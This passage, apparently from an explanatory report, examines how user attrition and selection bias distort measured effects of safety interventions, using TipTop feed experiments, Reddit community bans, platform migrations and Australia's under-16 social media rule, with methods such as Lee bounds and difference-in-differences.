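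Kalra also ranked users by how toxic their feeds had been in December 2022. The table compares the bottom and top fifths, giving the average on the normal feed first and on the random feed second.

| | Least toxic fifth | Most toxic fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 9.6 → 12.9 | 37.6 → 19.0 |
| All posts viewed | 227 → 228 | 329 → 252 |
| Hours on the platform | 4.6 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 5.3 |
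| Toxic posts shared | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

The users who had seen the most toxic content reduced their viewing by 23%, more than any other group. Those who had seen the least viewed as many posts as before, but more of those posts were toxic, because a random feed moves everyone's exposure closer to the average. The fall in toxic posts viewed therefore came from the users whose departure would most improve the platform's figures.

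### Time on other apps

Kalra surveyed 8,387 users, about half from each group, first through WhatsApp and later by telephone. Among people with the most toxic feeds before the experiment, those given the random feed reported spending more time on other apps. The p-value was 0.06, meaning a difference this large would appear about 6% of the time if the random feed had no effect. Kalra found no such pattern among people with less toxic feeds.

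This is suggestive evidence of displacement, but it is weaker than implied by the paper's abstract, which states that the most affected users switched to other apps. Only about 40% of people answered the telephone surveys, and the random feed could have influenced who was willing to answer. The surveys also didn't record what people saw on the other apps. They found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and were large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more.

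On average, people in the most toxic fifth saw 18.6 fewer toxic posts a month and spent 2.1 fewer hours on TipTop, where the normal feed had shown them about 5 toxic posts an hour. If they spent all the lost time on an equally toxic app, they would see about 10 toxic posts there, still fewer than the 18.6 they avoided. The other app would have to show them 9 an hour to cancel the benefit.

The result is less favourable for the average user, who saw 5.0 fewer toxic posts with the random feed and spent 2.5 fewer hours on it. An equally toxic app would show 6.7 toxic posts in that time, so users who moved all of it to such an app would see more toxic posts in total than before. This calculation relies on the same imprecise figure for time on the normal feed.

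### Sorting users by what they would have done

Kalra's averages include everyone TipTop assigned to a feed. A company may also want to know whether its product got better for the people who would have used it either way, who are the always-stayers in the chatbot example. Defining this group requires considering what each person would do under both versions, not just what they did under one.

*Informed decision‐making* credits this approach, called principal stratification, to the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* applies it to feeding tubes, sorting patients by survival into the same four groups as in the invented drug trial. The corresponding groups of chatbot users are:

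- always-stayers, who would stay with either version;
- people who would leave only if they got the new version;
- people who would stay only if they got the new version;
- people who would leave either way.

The version a person is assigned doesn't change which of these groups they belong to. As *Hard, harder, hardest* points out, group membership therefore works like a characteristic recorded before the experiment, such as age. Random assignment spreads each group evenly across the two versions, so a comparison within a group is fair. The rate of bad replies can be compared this way only among always-stayers, because only they would have replies to grade under both versions.

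But the company's records mix the groups together:

| | Users who stayed | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Always-stayers, and people who stay only with the new version | People who leave only with the new version, and people who leave either way |
| Old version | Always-stayers, and people who leave only with the new version | People who stay only with the new version, and people who leave either way |

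Comparing the people who stayed in each row therefore compares two different mixtures.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the approach is. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed an HIV vaccine's effect on people who would become infected with or without it, and objected, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra, who had used the approach for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be very small, or may not exist, in which case the effect on it is of doubtful use for decisions.

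In the chatbot example, 940 of the 1,000 users are always-stayers, but they include only 40 of the 100 high-risk users. The effect on always-stayers leaves out the other 60, whom a safety team would probably care about most.

### Lee's trimming bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to bound the effect on always-stayers without identifying them. He was studying a job-training programme, where only people who had found work had wages.

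The method assumes random assignment and that the treatment changes attrition in only one direction. If a new version drives some users away, it must not also keep anyone who would have left the old one. The third group in the list above is then empty, so everyone who stays with the new version is an always-stayer. The people who stay with the old version include both always-stayers and users the new version would have driven away.

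Let s₀ be the share of users who stay with the old version and s₁ the share who stay with the new one. Because of random assignment, always-stayers make up a share s₁ of both groups. The fraction of old-version stayers who are not always-stayers is therefore

p = (s₀ − s₁) ÷ s₀

The data don't show which people make up this fraction, so Lee considers the two extremes. Removing the fraction p with the highest outcomes gives the lowest average the always-stayers could have had under the old version, and removing the fraction p with the lowest outcomes gives the highest average. Subtracting each average from the average for the new version gives the two bounds on the effect.

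In the chatbot example, suppose each version has 1,000 users and nobody receives more than one undesired response. With the old version, everyone stays and 109 users receive one. With the new version, 60 users leave and 49 of the remaining 940 (5.2%) receive one. So p is 6%, and the analyst has to remove 60 users from the old-version group.

- If all 60 had received an undesired response, 49 of the other 940 had received one, or 5.2%. The effect on always-stayers is then 0.
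- If none of the 60 had received one, 109 of the other 940 had, or 11.6%. The effect is then −6.4 percentage points.

The naive comparison of 49 in 940 with 109 in 1,000 gives −5.7 points, which is within the bounds but near the favourable end. The true effect is at the other end, because in the example the update didn't change the replies. The company can't tell from the bounds which figure is right, but it can see that its data are consistent with no improvement.

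Information from before the update can narrow the range. Suppose the company had already identified the 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk users from their histories. No low-risk users leave, and 9 of the 900 receive an undesired response with either version, so the effect on them is 0. All 100 high-risk users receive one with the old version. With the new version, 60 leave and the 40 who stay all receive one. Removing any 60 of the 100 from the old version's results still leaves a rate of 100%, so the effect on high-risk always-stayers is also 0. Real groups are never this uniform, but a good measure of earlier risk could make the bounds much narrower.

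The one-direction assumption must hold in the example because nobody leaves the old version. Real services lose users under both versions, and a safety update could easily cause some users to leave and others to stay. Suppose it drives away 80 users who dislike refusals but keeps 20 who would have left after an alarming reply. The groups then differ by 60 users, so the analyst removes 60 when the correct number is 80. The analyst also wrongly counts the 20 users the update kept as always-stayers, and the bounds may miss the true effect.

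### Counting everyone assigned

The intention-to-treat comparison avoids this assumption by dividing by all 1,000 users in each group. In the example, 49 users received an undesired response with the new version and 109 with the old one, a difference of −6.0 percentage points.

This covers only the company's own replies. If each of the 60 people who left received an undesired response from another chatbot, the total would be 109 in both groups, and the update would have protected nobody. Lee's bounds apply only to the 940 people who stayed, so they don't solve this problem either.

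Kalra's counts are also intention-to-treat figures, because they include users who left TipTop and record zero posts for them. Users leaving therefore doesn't bias the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed on TipTop. But the counts exclude toxic posts those users saw elsewhere, which is why the survey matters despite its weaknesses.

An experiment like this needs a group that goes without the intervention, which can be hard to justify for a safety measure. Android Authority relays a Bloomberg report that TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop harmful content from overwhelming users. TikTok reportedly kept the old version for 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure how the change affected use of the app. Senators later questioned TikTok about the experiment, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026).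 TipTop's control group was easier to defend because it kept the product that everyone else had.

### Kalra's checks on users who left

TipTop lost 3.0% of users with the normal feed and 3.6% of those with the random one. The difference is small but statistically significant. Kalra gives two reasons to think it did not distort the results, but neither is fully convincing.

One is a regression that adjusts for users' characteristics, such as age, gender and earlier viewing. The effect of the random feed on leaving is no longer significant after this adjustment, and Kalra concludes that the problem is removed. But the adjusted estimate is 1.4 percentage points, more than twice the original 0.6, and it loses significance only because it is much less precise. The regression also shows no sign that an interest in toxic posts made treated users more likely to leave, although Kalra says in the introduction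 that it did.

The other is a set of Lee bounds, which Kalra describes as tight. For toxic posts viewed by the most toxic fifth of users, they run from −247.8 to −19.7, while the main estimate is −18.6. The estimate can fall just outside the bounds without being wrong, because it covers everyone assigned and the bounds cover only always-stayers. The width of the bounds is a more serious problem. Users in this fifth who had the normal feed saw 37.6 toxic posts on average, so a lower bound of −247.8 is possible only if the analyst removes at least 86% of those users.

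The reported rates of leaving would justify removing about 0.6%. If people in this fifth left about as often as other users, the lower bound should be close to −19. Kalra based the attrition rate on how likely users were to log on, which may explain the difference. The upper bound depends on how many toxic posts the very heaviest viewers saw, so it can't be calculated from the published averages.

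Kalra also enters zero for leavers when calculating proportions, such as the toxic share of posts viewed, although that share is undefined for someone who viewed no posts. With so few leavers, this probably has little effect on the results.

The more important selection at TipTop occurred among people who stayed. A user who cuts back from seven hours to four is still an always-stayer, so Lee's method removes nobody for cutting back. But any rate per hour, per view or per share leaves out the posts the user would have seen in the other three hours. Likewise, for a chatbot, bounds that account only for which users stay can leave a large bias in a rate calculated over conversations.

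### When filtering leaves use unchanged

Not every safety measure drives people away. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours talk under their real names. Each trial hid offensive content from half of its 100,000 users. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

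The first trial, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after another member had reported them. Many people had already seen a comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The researchers found no significant effect on eleven other measures, including visits, posts viewed and comments written.

A weak filter might explain that result, so the second trial, which began in November 2023, used a stronger one. It scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. As in the first trial, visits and the number of posts and comments viewed or written did not change significantly. People also wrote as much offensive content as before. The only other significant difference was that the comments people viewed were very slightly less toxic on average.

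Views of offensive posts fell by about 95% whether measured per user or per post viewed, because people used Nextdoor as much as before. Based on the published figures, any fall in visits was probably smaller than 3%. The researchers also found no change in use among people who had previously seen offensive comments. Selection therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding content without telling anyone doesn't change behaviour, even when the filter is strong. They contrast this with an earlier Facebook study in which people wrote fewer offensive comments after the platform removed one of theirs and notified them. The lack of notification is a plausible explanation for why authors didn't change their behaviour.

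For readers, a simpler explanation is that the filter removed very little. In the control group, only about 1 in 1,750 post views was of an offensive post. Hiding 95% of those leaves the feed almost unchanged, whereas TipTop replaced the whole feed. Nextdoor members may also find it harder to leave, since a rival service is useful to them only if their neighbours are on it. People can replace a chatbot much more easily.

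Filtering can reduce use of a platform when it hides more content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2023), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension classified 6.6% of the content as toxic, a far larger share than on Nextdoor. Volunteers with the filter viewed 23% less content on Facebook, and their own posts became less toxic.

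## Reddit's community bans and the users who left

Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject. A ban closes a subreddit and removes its posts, but its members can still use the rest of the site. Because every member loses the subreddit at once, researchers can't compare them with randomly chosen members who kept it, as Kalra could on TipTop.

If toxic comments become rarer after Reddit bans a community, its members may have started to behave better, or they may have gone quiet or left for a site with looser rules. Reddit's records show which accounts stopped posting, but not why. The person behind a silent account may have lost interest, kept reading without posting, returned under a new name or started posting the same things elsewhere.

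### The Great Ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits for promoting hate, including r/The_Donald, a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) studied 16,828 regular users of 15 of the most popular banned communities. Nobody could comment in those communities after the ban, so the researchers compared what the users wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before it and the seven months after. A program called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1.

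Of the 16,540 users who had commented elsewhere on Reddit before the ban, 2,577 (15.6%) posted no comments in the next seven months. In 14 of the 15 communities, the users who left had been more toxic on average than those who stayed.

The users who stayed became slightly less toxic. The first study found a 6.6% drop. A follow-up by Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added a comparison group and found a 4.1% drop, but the smaller figure seems to come mainly from using means instead of medians. The remaining users' mean toxicity score fell from 0.147 to 0.141, which is a 4.1% drop even without the comparison group. The paper describes a decrease in all 15 communities, but its table of means shows no change for r/The_Donald and a rise in three smaller communities.

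An average over the remaining users excludes those who left, whose mean score had been 0.167. If Reddit had compared everyone active before the ban with everyone active after it, the mean would have fallen from 0.150 to 0.141, or 6%. About a third of that fall would have been a composition effect, caused by the departure of users whose scores were above average as a group.

The average also excludes the 2.2 million comments that these users wrote in the banned communities, about a fifth of their pre-ban comments in the data. Removing those comments kept other Reddit users from seeing them, a possible benefit that comparing comments elsewhere can't measure.

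An average score also doesn't show how much people write. The users' comments elsewhere on Reddit fell by 32%, but the comparison group's comments fell by 28%, so little of the 32% drop is clearly due to the ban. The comparison group's comments probably fell because the researchers chose both groups for having been active earlier, and unusually active people tend to become less active over time.

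A small average change can hide large individual ones. Scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5% of the remaining users. Cima and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 70%, but that is correct only for someone who started near the average. A user whose score went from 0.30 to 0.41 is also in this group, with a rise of 37%.

Some large rises in toxicity would happen by chance, especially among people who wrote few comments. But the pattern was the same among users with steady activity. In the banned communities, almost 6% of users had toxicity changes of more than 0.25 in either direction, compared with about 0.2% in the comparison group. So a backlash probably did occur, though it seems to have been limited, since only 16% of users became both more toxic and more active.

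### Difference-in-differences

Toxicity on Reddit might have fallen in the second half of 2020 without any ban. The pandemic and the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May affected what people wrote about. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such general changes by subtracting the change in a group the ban did not affect.

In an invented example, 20% of comments by members of a banned community are toxic before the ban and 15% after it. In a comparison group, the rate falls from 10% to 8%.

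1. The change among members of the banned community is 15 − 20 = −5 percentage points.
2. The change in the comparison group is 8 − 10 = −2 points.
3. The estimated effect of the ban is −5 − (−2) = −3 points.

The method assumes that, without the ban, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount, so the members' rate would have fallen to 18%. This parallel-trends assumption doesn't require the groups to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether the two rates were changing by similar amounts before the ban, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

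For the Great Ban, Cima and colleagues drew a comparison group of about 17,000 users from three large forums, r/askreddit, r/politics and r/worldnews. None of these users had commented in the 15 banned communities. The researchers considered smaller forums closer in subject to the banned communities, but the ban affected some of those too. For example, r/donaldtrump had little activity until r/The_Donald's closure sent people there.

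| Mean toxicity of users who stayed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned communities | 0.147 | 0.141 | −0.006 |
| Comparison group | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |

These figures give an effect of −0.005, or 3.4%. The paper reports −0.006, and rounding may explain the difference. Toxicity in the two groups followed parallel trends before the ban. The comparison group also makes the departures easier to interpret, because only about 2% of its users stopped posting, compared with 15.6% of the users affected by the ban.

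### How departures break the comparison

Departures can bias this method's estimate in two ways. In the example, suppose that 80 members have a toxic rate of 15% and 20 have a rate of 40%, which averages to 20% if they all write equally often. Everyone's rate would fall by 2 points with or without the ban, and the ban only causes the 20 to leave. The average among active members then falls from 20% to 13%. Subtracting the 2 points that would have occurred anyway leaves an estimated 5-point improvement from the ban, even though the ban didn't lower any member's rate.

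The usual remedy, also used for the Great Ban, is to compare the people who stayed with their own earlier comments. Their rate falls from 15% to 13%, the same 2-point drop as in the comparison group, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

But this remedy fails if the people who leave would have changed differently from those who stay. Suppose instead that all 100 members start at 20%. Without the ban, 50 of them would fall to 10% and 50 would rise to 26%, for an average of 18%. The ban drives away 20 of those who are becoming more toxic and doesn't change what the rest write. The remaining 80 average 16%, a fall of 4 points, and the method now shows a 2-point improvement. Data from before the ban would not reveal the problem, because everyone's rate was the same then.

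In *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024) prove that applying the method only to people observed both before and after an intervention does not usually give a meaningful effect when staying is related to the outcome. They adapt Lee's trimming bounds to give a range for the effect on always-stayers, the people who would stay with or without the intervention.

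For this bias to explain the whole result for the Great Ban, the 2,577 users who left would have had to go from 0.167 to about 0.193. This rough calculation assumes that the ban changed nobody's behaviour and that all its users together would have followed the comparison group's trend. The increase would be as large as the biggest average change among the remaining users of any of the 15 communities, so departures alone probably don't explain the fall, but they could explain part of it.

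The method also assumes that people do not react before the intervention, which *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) sets out formally. This is doubtful for r/The_Donald, because Reddit had stopped most members from posting there on 26 February 2020, four months before the ban, and many had moved to a new site. Cima and colleagues defined regular users as people who commented in a banned community every month from December to March. Anyone who left Reddit at the end of February is missing from their sample, so the 15.6% does not include these earlier departures.

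### Following users to their new sites

To learn what happened to people who left, researchers need to find them again. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) did this for r/The_Donald and r/Incels. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. Both communities set up their own websites, thedonald.win and incels.co, and encouraged members to move there.

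The researchers collected posts and comments from the 120 days before and after each move. They assumed that identical usernames on the old and new sites belonged to the same person, which is plausible because thedonald.win let people reserve their Reddit names. They matched 8,651 users from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels.

They measured the change at the moment of the move with a regression discontinuity design like the one described for Character.AI, but used the date instead of age and left out the 15 days on either side of the move.

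| | r/The_Donald to thedonald.win | r/Incels to incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| People posting in the 120 days before and after | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments in the 120 days before and after | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
| Immediate drop in daily active users, as a share of the earlier average | 65% | 116% |
| Immediate drop in daily posts | 55% | 73% |
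| Immediate drop in daily newcomers | 30% | 150% |

A drop can exceed 100% of r/Incels' earlier average because the subreddit was growing quickly. That average was about 670 active users a day, but the trend line had reached about 960 by the time of the ban. The new site started at about 180.

Both communities had far fewer users after moving, but not clearly fewer posts. Over the whole four months, thedonald.win had only 10% fewer posts than r/The_Donald, and incels.co had 15% more than r/Incels. A few days of Reddit data are missing or unreliable, so the real increase for Incels may be smaller. r/Incels would probably have kept growing without the ban, and the figure for the immediate drop accounts for that. On thedonald.win, much of the later growth came after the killing of George Floyd.

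The average number of posts per person was higher on the new sites mainly because the people who moved had already been unusually active, rather than because the bans had energised them. On Reddit, matched users from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts in 120 days, compared with 37 for all the community's users. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less on thedonald.win and 31% less on incels.co.

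Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the most active quarter of matched users cut their posting by about three quarters, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Part of this pattern would appear without any ban, since people who are posting unusually often or rarely tend to return to their normal rate. Matched users also had to have posted at least once on each site, so someone with a single Reddit post could not have posted less after moving.

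### Smaller, and perhaps more extreme

The researchers looked for two signs of radicalisation. One was fixation, an angry preoccupation with a person or cause, which they measured through posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats or feminism. The other was strong identification with the group, which they measured partly through words such as "we" and "they".

On thedonald.win, the share of these posts that were highly toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average, and then slowly declined. Words such as "we" became about a third more common at first. Toxicity also rose by about 32% among matched users, so a change in membership can't be the whole explanation. But that figure covers only people with at least one toxic post on each site, so it leaves out anyone who stopped writing toxic posts after moving.

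After the move, members of both communities mentioned their usual targets less often, and the researchers found no significant change in toxicity on incels.co. They conclude that a ban may produce "a smaller but more extreme community elsewhere", but stress that they saw the increase in only one of the two cases.

The evidence doesn't show whether the total number of toxic posts rose or fell. Thedonald.win had slightly fewer posts, and favourite targets came up less often, but a larger share of the posts about those targets was toxic. The results for r/The_Donald held when the researchers excluded everything after George Floyd's death.

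Moving to another site does not always make people more toxic. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, followed users from Twitter to Gettr, a site popular with the far right. People who used both were more toxic on Twitter, where they could abuse their political opponents. Users may be less abusive on a site with looser rules if the people they want to attack aren't there.

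### Newcomers on Voat

Many members of other banned communities went to Voat, a site much like Reddit but with very little moderation. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions, also follows some of them by matching names. Because it includes only people it found on both sites, it can show how those who moved behaved, but not what share of members moved.

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* separates people who left Reddit for Voat from those who used both sites. People from the two communities it studied generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit. People who used both sites would not count as having left in Reddit's data, even though some of their conversations had moved to Voat.

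Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate in June 2015 under its harassment policy. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) found that posts in the linked Voat community rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. Posts about moving between sites rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because other posts increased much faster. Ahmed cautions that these figures don't identify anyone who moved, and without matched names it is hard to tell how many people did.

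New arrivals can also affect people who had nothing to do with the ban. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of Voat's general forums, such as those for gaming, technology and funny pictures. Toxicity there doubled over a period that included four waves of Reddit bans. In most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became central to the discussion, so the change seems to have come from their numbers rather than from a few influential users.

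The researchers could not separate people displaced by bans from others who found Voat on their own, so the bans may explain only part of the increase. But neither Reddit's own data nor a study that followed only banned users would show any harm to Voat's existing members.

### Why most of the audience doesn't follow

If everyone followed banned people to their new sites, a ban would only move the problem. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, using 165 bans of 101 influencers, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. They measured Google searches for each person and views of their Wikipedia page. People can use Google and Wikipedia whichever social network they are on.

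The study used difference-in-differences to compare influencers who had just been banned with others who would be banned later. The later group is probably more similar to the first than influencers who never broke the rules would be, which makes it a sensible comparison. Twelve months after a ban, attention was 63% lower on Google (margin of error 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%) than it would otherwise have been. These margins are wide, but both results show a substantial fall.

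Trends in the two groups were parallel until the month before the ban, when attention to the people about to be banned jumped, probably because of the event that provoked the ban. The researchers argue that because such events increase attention, the true effect of a ban is at least as large as their estimate. That is likely in most cases, though a scandal could also make someone lose a job or an audience without any ban.

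Searches and page views can miss devoted followers, who may go directly to an influencer's new site and never search for the name again. The study therefore shows that general interest fell, but not that the most committed followers watched less.

Displacement is rarely complete because much of an audience never deliberately chose to follow the influencer or community. People come across an influencer in a feed, or find a subreddit through Reddit's search and front page. After a ban they have to look for the new site, and many don't care enough to. The figures for r/The_Donald fit this explanation. Matched names suggest that at least 11% of its users moved to thedonald.win. That site had 38,510 users in total, so no more than 48% moved there if each person had one account. For r/Incels the range is 2% to 13%. Others may have gone elsewhere, including to another subreddit, r/Braincels.

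People who have already sought out a fringe site are more likely to find another one. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panels that recorded the online activity of 112,705 people across sites. While Parler was offline, rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media increased. These panels follow people across sites without matching usernames, and they include people who read without posting.

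### When staying looks like hardening

Even without a ban, a change in who keeps posting can look like a change in what people think. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, analysed 871,955 posts and comments from the subreddit r/Brexit between 2015 and 2021. They divided these years into 27 periods separated by political events, and found that 70.5% of the people who posted did so in only one period.

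The researchers trained a language model to label each comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neutral, and gave each user a score for each period. Their formula simplifies to

score = P ÷ (P + N) − A ÷ (A + N)

where P, A and N are the numbers of pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit and neutral comments, and a fraction with nothing in it counts as zero. A score of 1 is entirely pro-Brexit and −1 entirely anti-Brexit.

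Users who came back took a side (had a nonzero score) in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for all active users. But their scores were weaker on average, ignoring direction (0.157, compared with 0.177), so the first measure alone is not enough to conclude that the debate was hardening.

Both differences can arise simply because returning users write more. They averaged 18.5 comments per period, compared with 3.8 for those who left. Suppose every user has the same 5% chance of taking a side in each comment. Someone who writes 4 comments then has a 19% chance of taking a side at least once, and someone who writes 18 has a 60% chance. But a person whose only comment is pro-Brexit scores 1, while a person with one pro-Brexit comment and nine neutral ones scores 0.1. Frequent posters are therefore more likely to take a side at least once and look milder when they do, even if everyone has the same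 opinions.

After adjusting for how much people posted and how many others they interacted with, Rizoiu and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of a user's views and whether they returned. Among those who returned, a user's current position best predicted their later one. The model that labels comments makes many mistakes, which affect the scores but not the count of returning users. To find out whether opinions have hardened, a researcher should compare the same people over time and allow for changes in how much they post.

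## Australia's under-16 social media rule: accounts removed and children followed

Australia's national age limit for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. The country's online safety regulator is surveying the same children before and after the change, whether or not they keep their accounts, whereas most studies of Reddit's bans could follow only people who reappeared under the same name. A month after the limit took effect, the regulator announced that platforms had restricted 4.7 million accounts, but its survey later found much smaller changes in what children did.

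### What the rule covers

The law requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Parliament passed it in November 2024, and companies that don't comply could face fines of up to AU$50 million, according to the journal editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty. When the rule began, the regulator, eSafety, considered ten platforms to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

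The rule applies to accounts, not to use. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in.

### What 4.7 million counts

eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) reports that major companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. These were accounts that the companies had identified as belonging to children under 16. eSafety published no figures for individual platforms. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was "very pleased with these preliminary results" but acknowledged reports that some under-16s still had active accounts.

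One child can have many accounts. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the study protocol for eSafety's survey, estimates that deactivations would affect about 1,194,000 young people. That would mean roughly four accounts each.

Like Character.AI's count of harmful chats with known minors, the number of removed accounts doesn't measure what the children did next. A child who lost a TikTok account might have stopped using TikTok, opened a new account with a false age, borrowed a sister's account or moved to another app.

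eSafety did look for signs of movement to other platforms. It found that downloads of other apps had jumped, without a matching rise in use.

### A cohort recruited before the rule

In November and December 2025, the Social Research Centre, a survey company working for eSafety, recruited 4,121 pairs of one parent and one child aged 10 to 16. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026) describes further surveys of the cohort at about 6, 12 and 24 months, along with interviews and group discussions.

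A child in this cohort stays in the denominator even after losing every account. Recruiting children later could bring the selection problem back, because researchers often find teenagers through social media. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) warn in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that the rule is likely to change who ends up in these samples. A study that advertised for 14-year-olds on Instagram in 2026 would mainly reach those who still used it.

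eSafety also wanted evidence that didn't depend on what children reported. It invited 3,036 participants to install software that records which phone apps they use and for how long. Only 940 agreed, 318 installed it, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Participants also gave permission to link their answers to school test results (443 children) and health records (283).

The 127 children are probably not typical, because both parent and child had to agree to the tracking, and a child with a secret account had a good reason to refuse. To protect privacy, the software does not record social media use in a web browser, so a child who lost an account and switched from the app to the website could appear to have stopped using social media.

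### Fewer accounts, almost as much use

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the three-month results for the 803 children who were still under 16 at the follow-up. Leaving out the others doesn't bias the comparison, since the rule can't affect when someone turns 16. The table gives the main changes, all of which were statistically significant. For messaging and gaming, eSafety tested the average frequency of use rather than the daily share shown here.

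| | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on at least one restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Used at least one restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Kick | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Used Pinterest | 16.6% | 21.8% |
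| Used BeReal | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parent unaware, among children who had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the restricted platforms fell by only about a twentieth. eSafety surveyed the same children before and after the rule, so it could see why use fell less. About 13% of the children had an account before the rule but not after. Most of them (10% of all children) still used a restricted platform without their own account, and the other 3% had used none in the past four weeks. Another 37% had an account in both surveys, and 5% had one only in the second.

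The survey also helps put the 4.7 million accounts in perspective. Adding up the shares for all ten platforms gives about 136 accounts per 100 children before the rule and 110 after it, counting one account per platform and only platforms the child had used in the past four weeks. Australia has roughly 1.7 million children aged 10 to 15, so they would have had about 2.3 million such accounts before the rule and about 430,000 fewer after it.

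The companies therefore restricted about eleven times as many accounts as the survey suggests children stopped using. Many of the 4.7 million were probably dormant or second accounts. Others may have belonged to children under 10 or to adults the companies mistook for children, and some children opened new accounts afterwards. Companies may also have restricted some accounts before the first survey, in which case the survey understates the fall. But the gap is so large that the number of restricted accounts is a poor guide to how many children lost access.

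### Why children still had accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had it, and they could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) answered that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37.1% the account gave their age as 16 or over, and for 18.2% the platform's age check had got their age wrong. Fewer had used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID (12.0%), had help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing one (8.5%) or used a VPN, which can hide a user's location (7.4%).

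eSafety concludes that inaction by the platforms was the main reason. The answers support this, but the false ages are harder to interpret. A child may have entered one years earlier, when most platforms had a minimum age of 13, or changed it to get around the new rule. eSafety also enforces the rule against these companies, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they or the rule itself is at fault. Stanford University's Social Media Lab and an outside advisory group reviewed the report, which provides some protection against bias.

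A University of Newcastle team put more emphasis on children's own efforts to get around the rule, following 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before it took effect until three months after. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), about 15% to 19% reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29% reported using someone else's account. The lead researcher, Courtney Barnes, called this "clear evidence of circumvention".

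The two findings are compatible. eSafety asked only children with their own accounts, so a child who used only a brother's account would not have been asked. Platforms that rarely check ages also give children little reason to find a way around the checks.

### Other apps, and parents who did not know

The increases in other activities are mixed evidence of displacement. Reddit and Kick are also restricted, so more use of them isn't a move away from restricted platforms. Some of the numbers are tiny, rising from about 2 children to 9 for Kick and from about 2 to 18 for BeReal.

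Messaging rose significantly among girls, who used social media as often as before. Boys used social media less often. If messaging had replaced social media, it should have risen most among the children who cut back. The increase could still be a response to the rule, for instance if friends who had lost accounts set up group chats.

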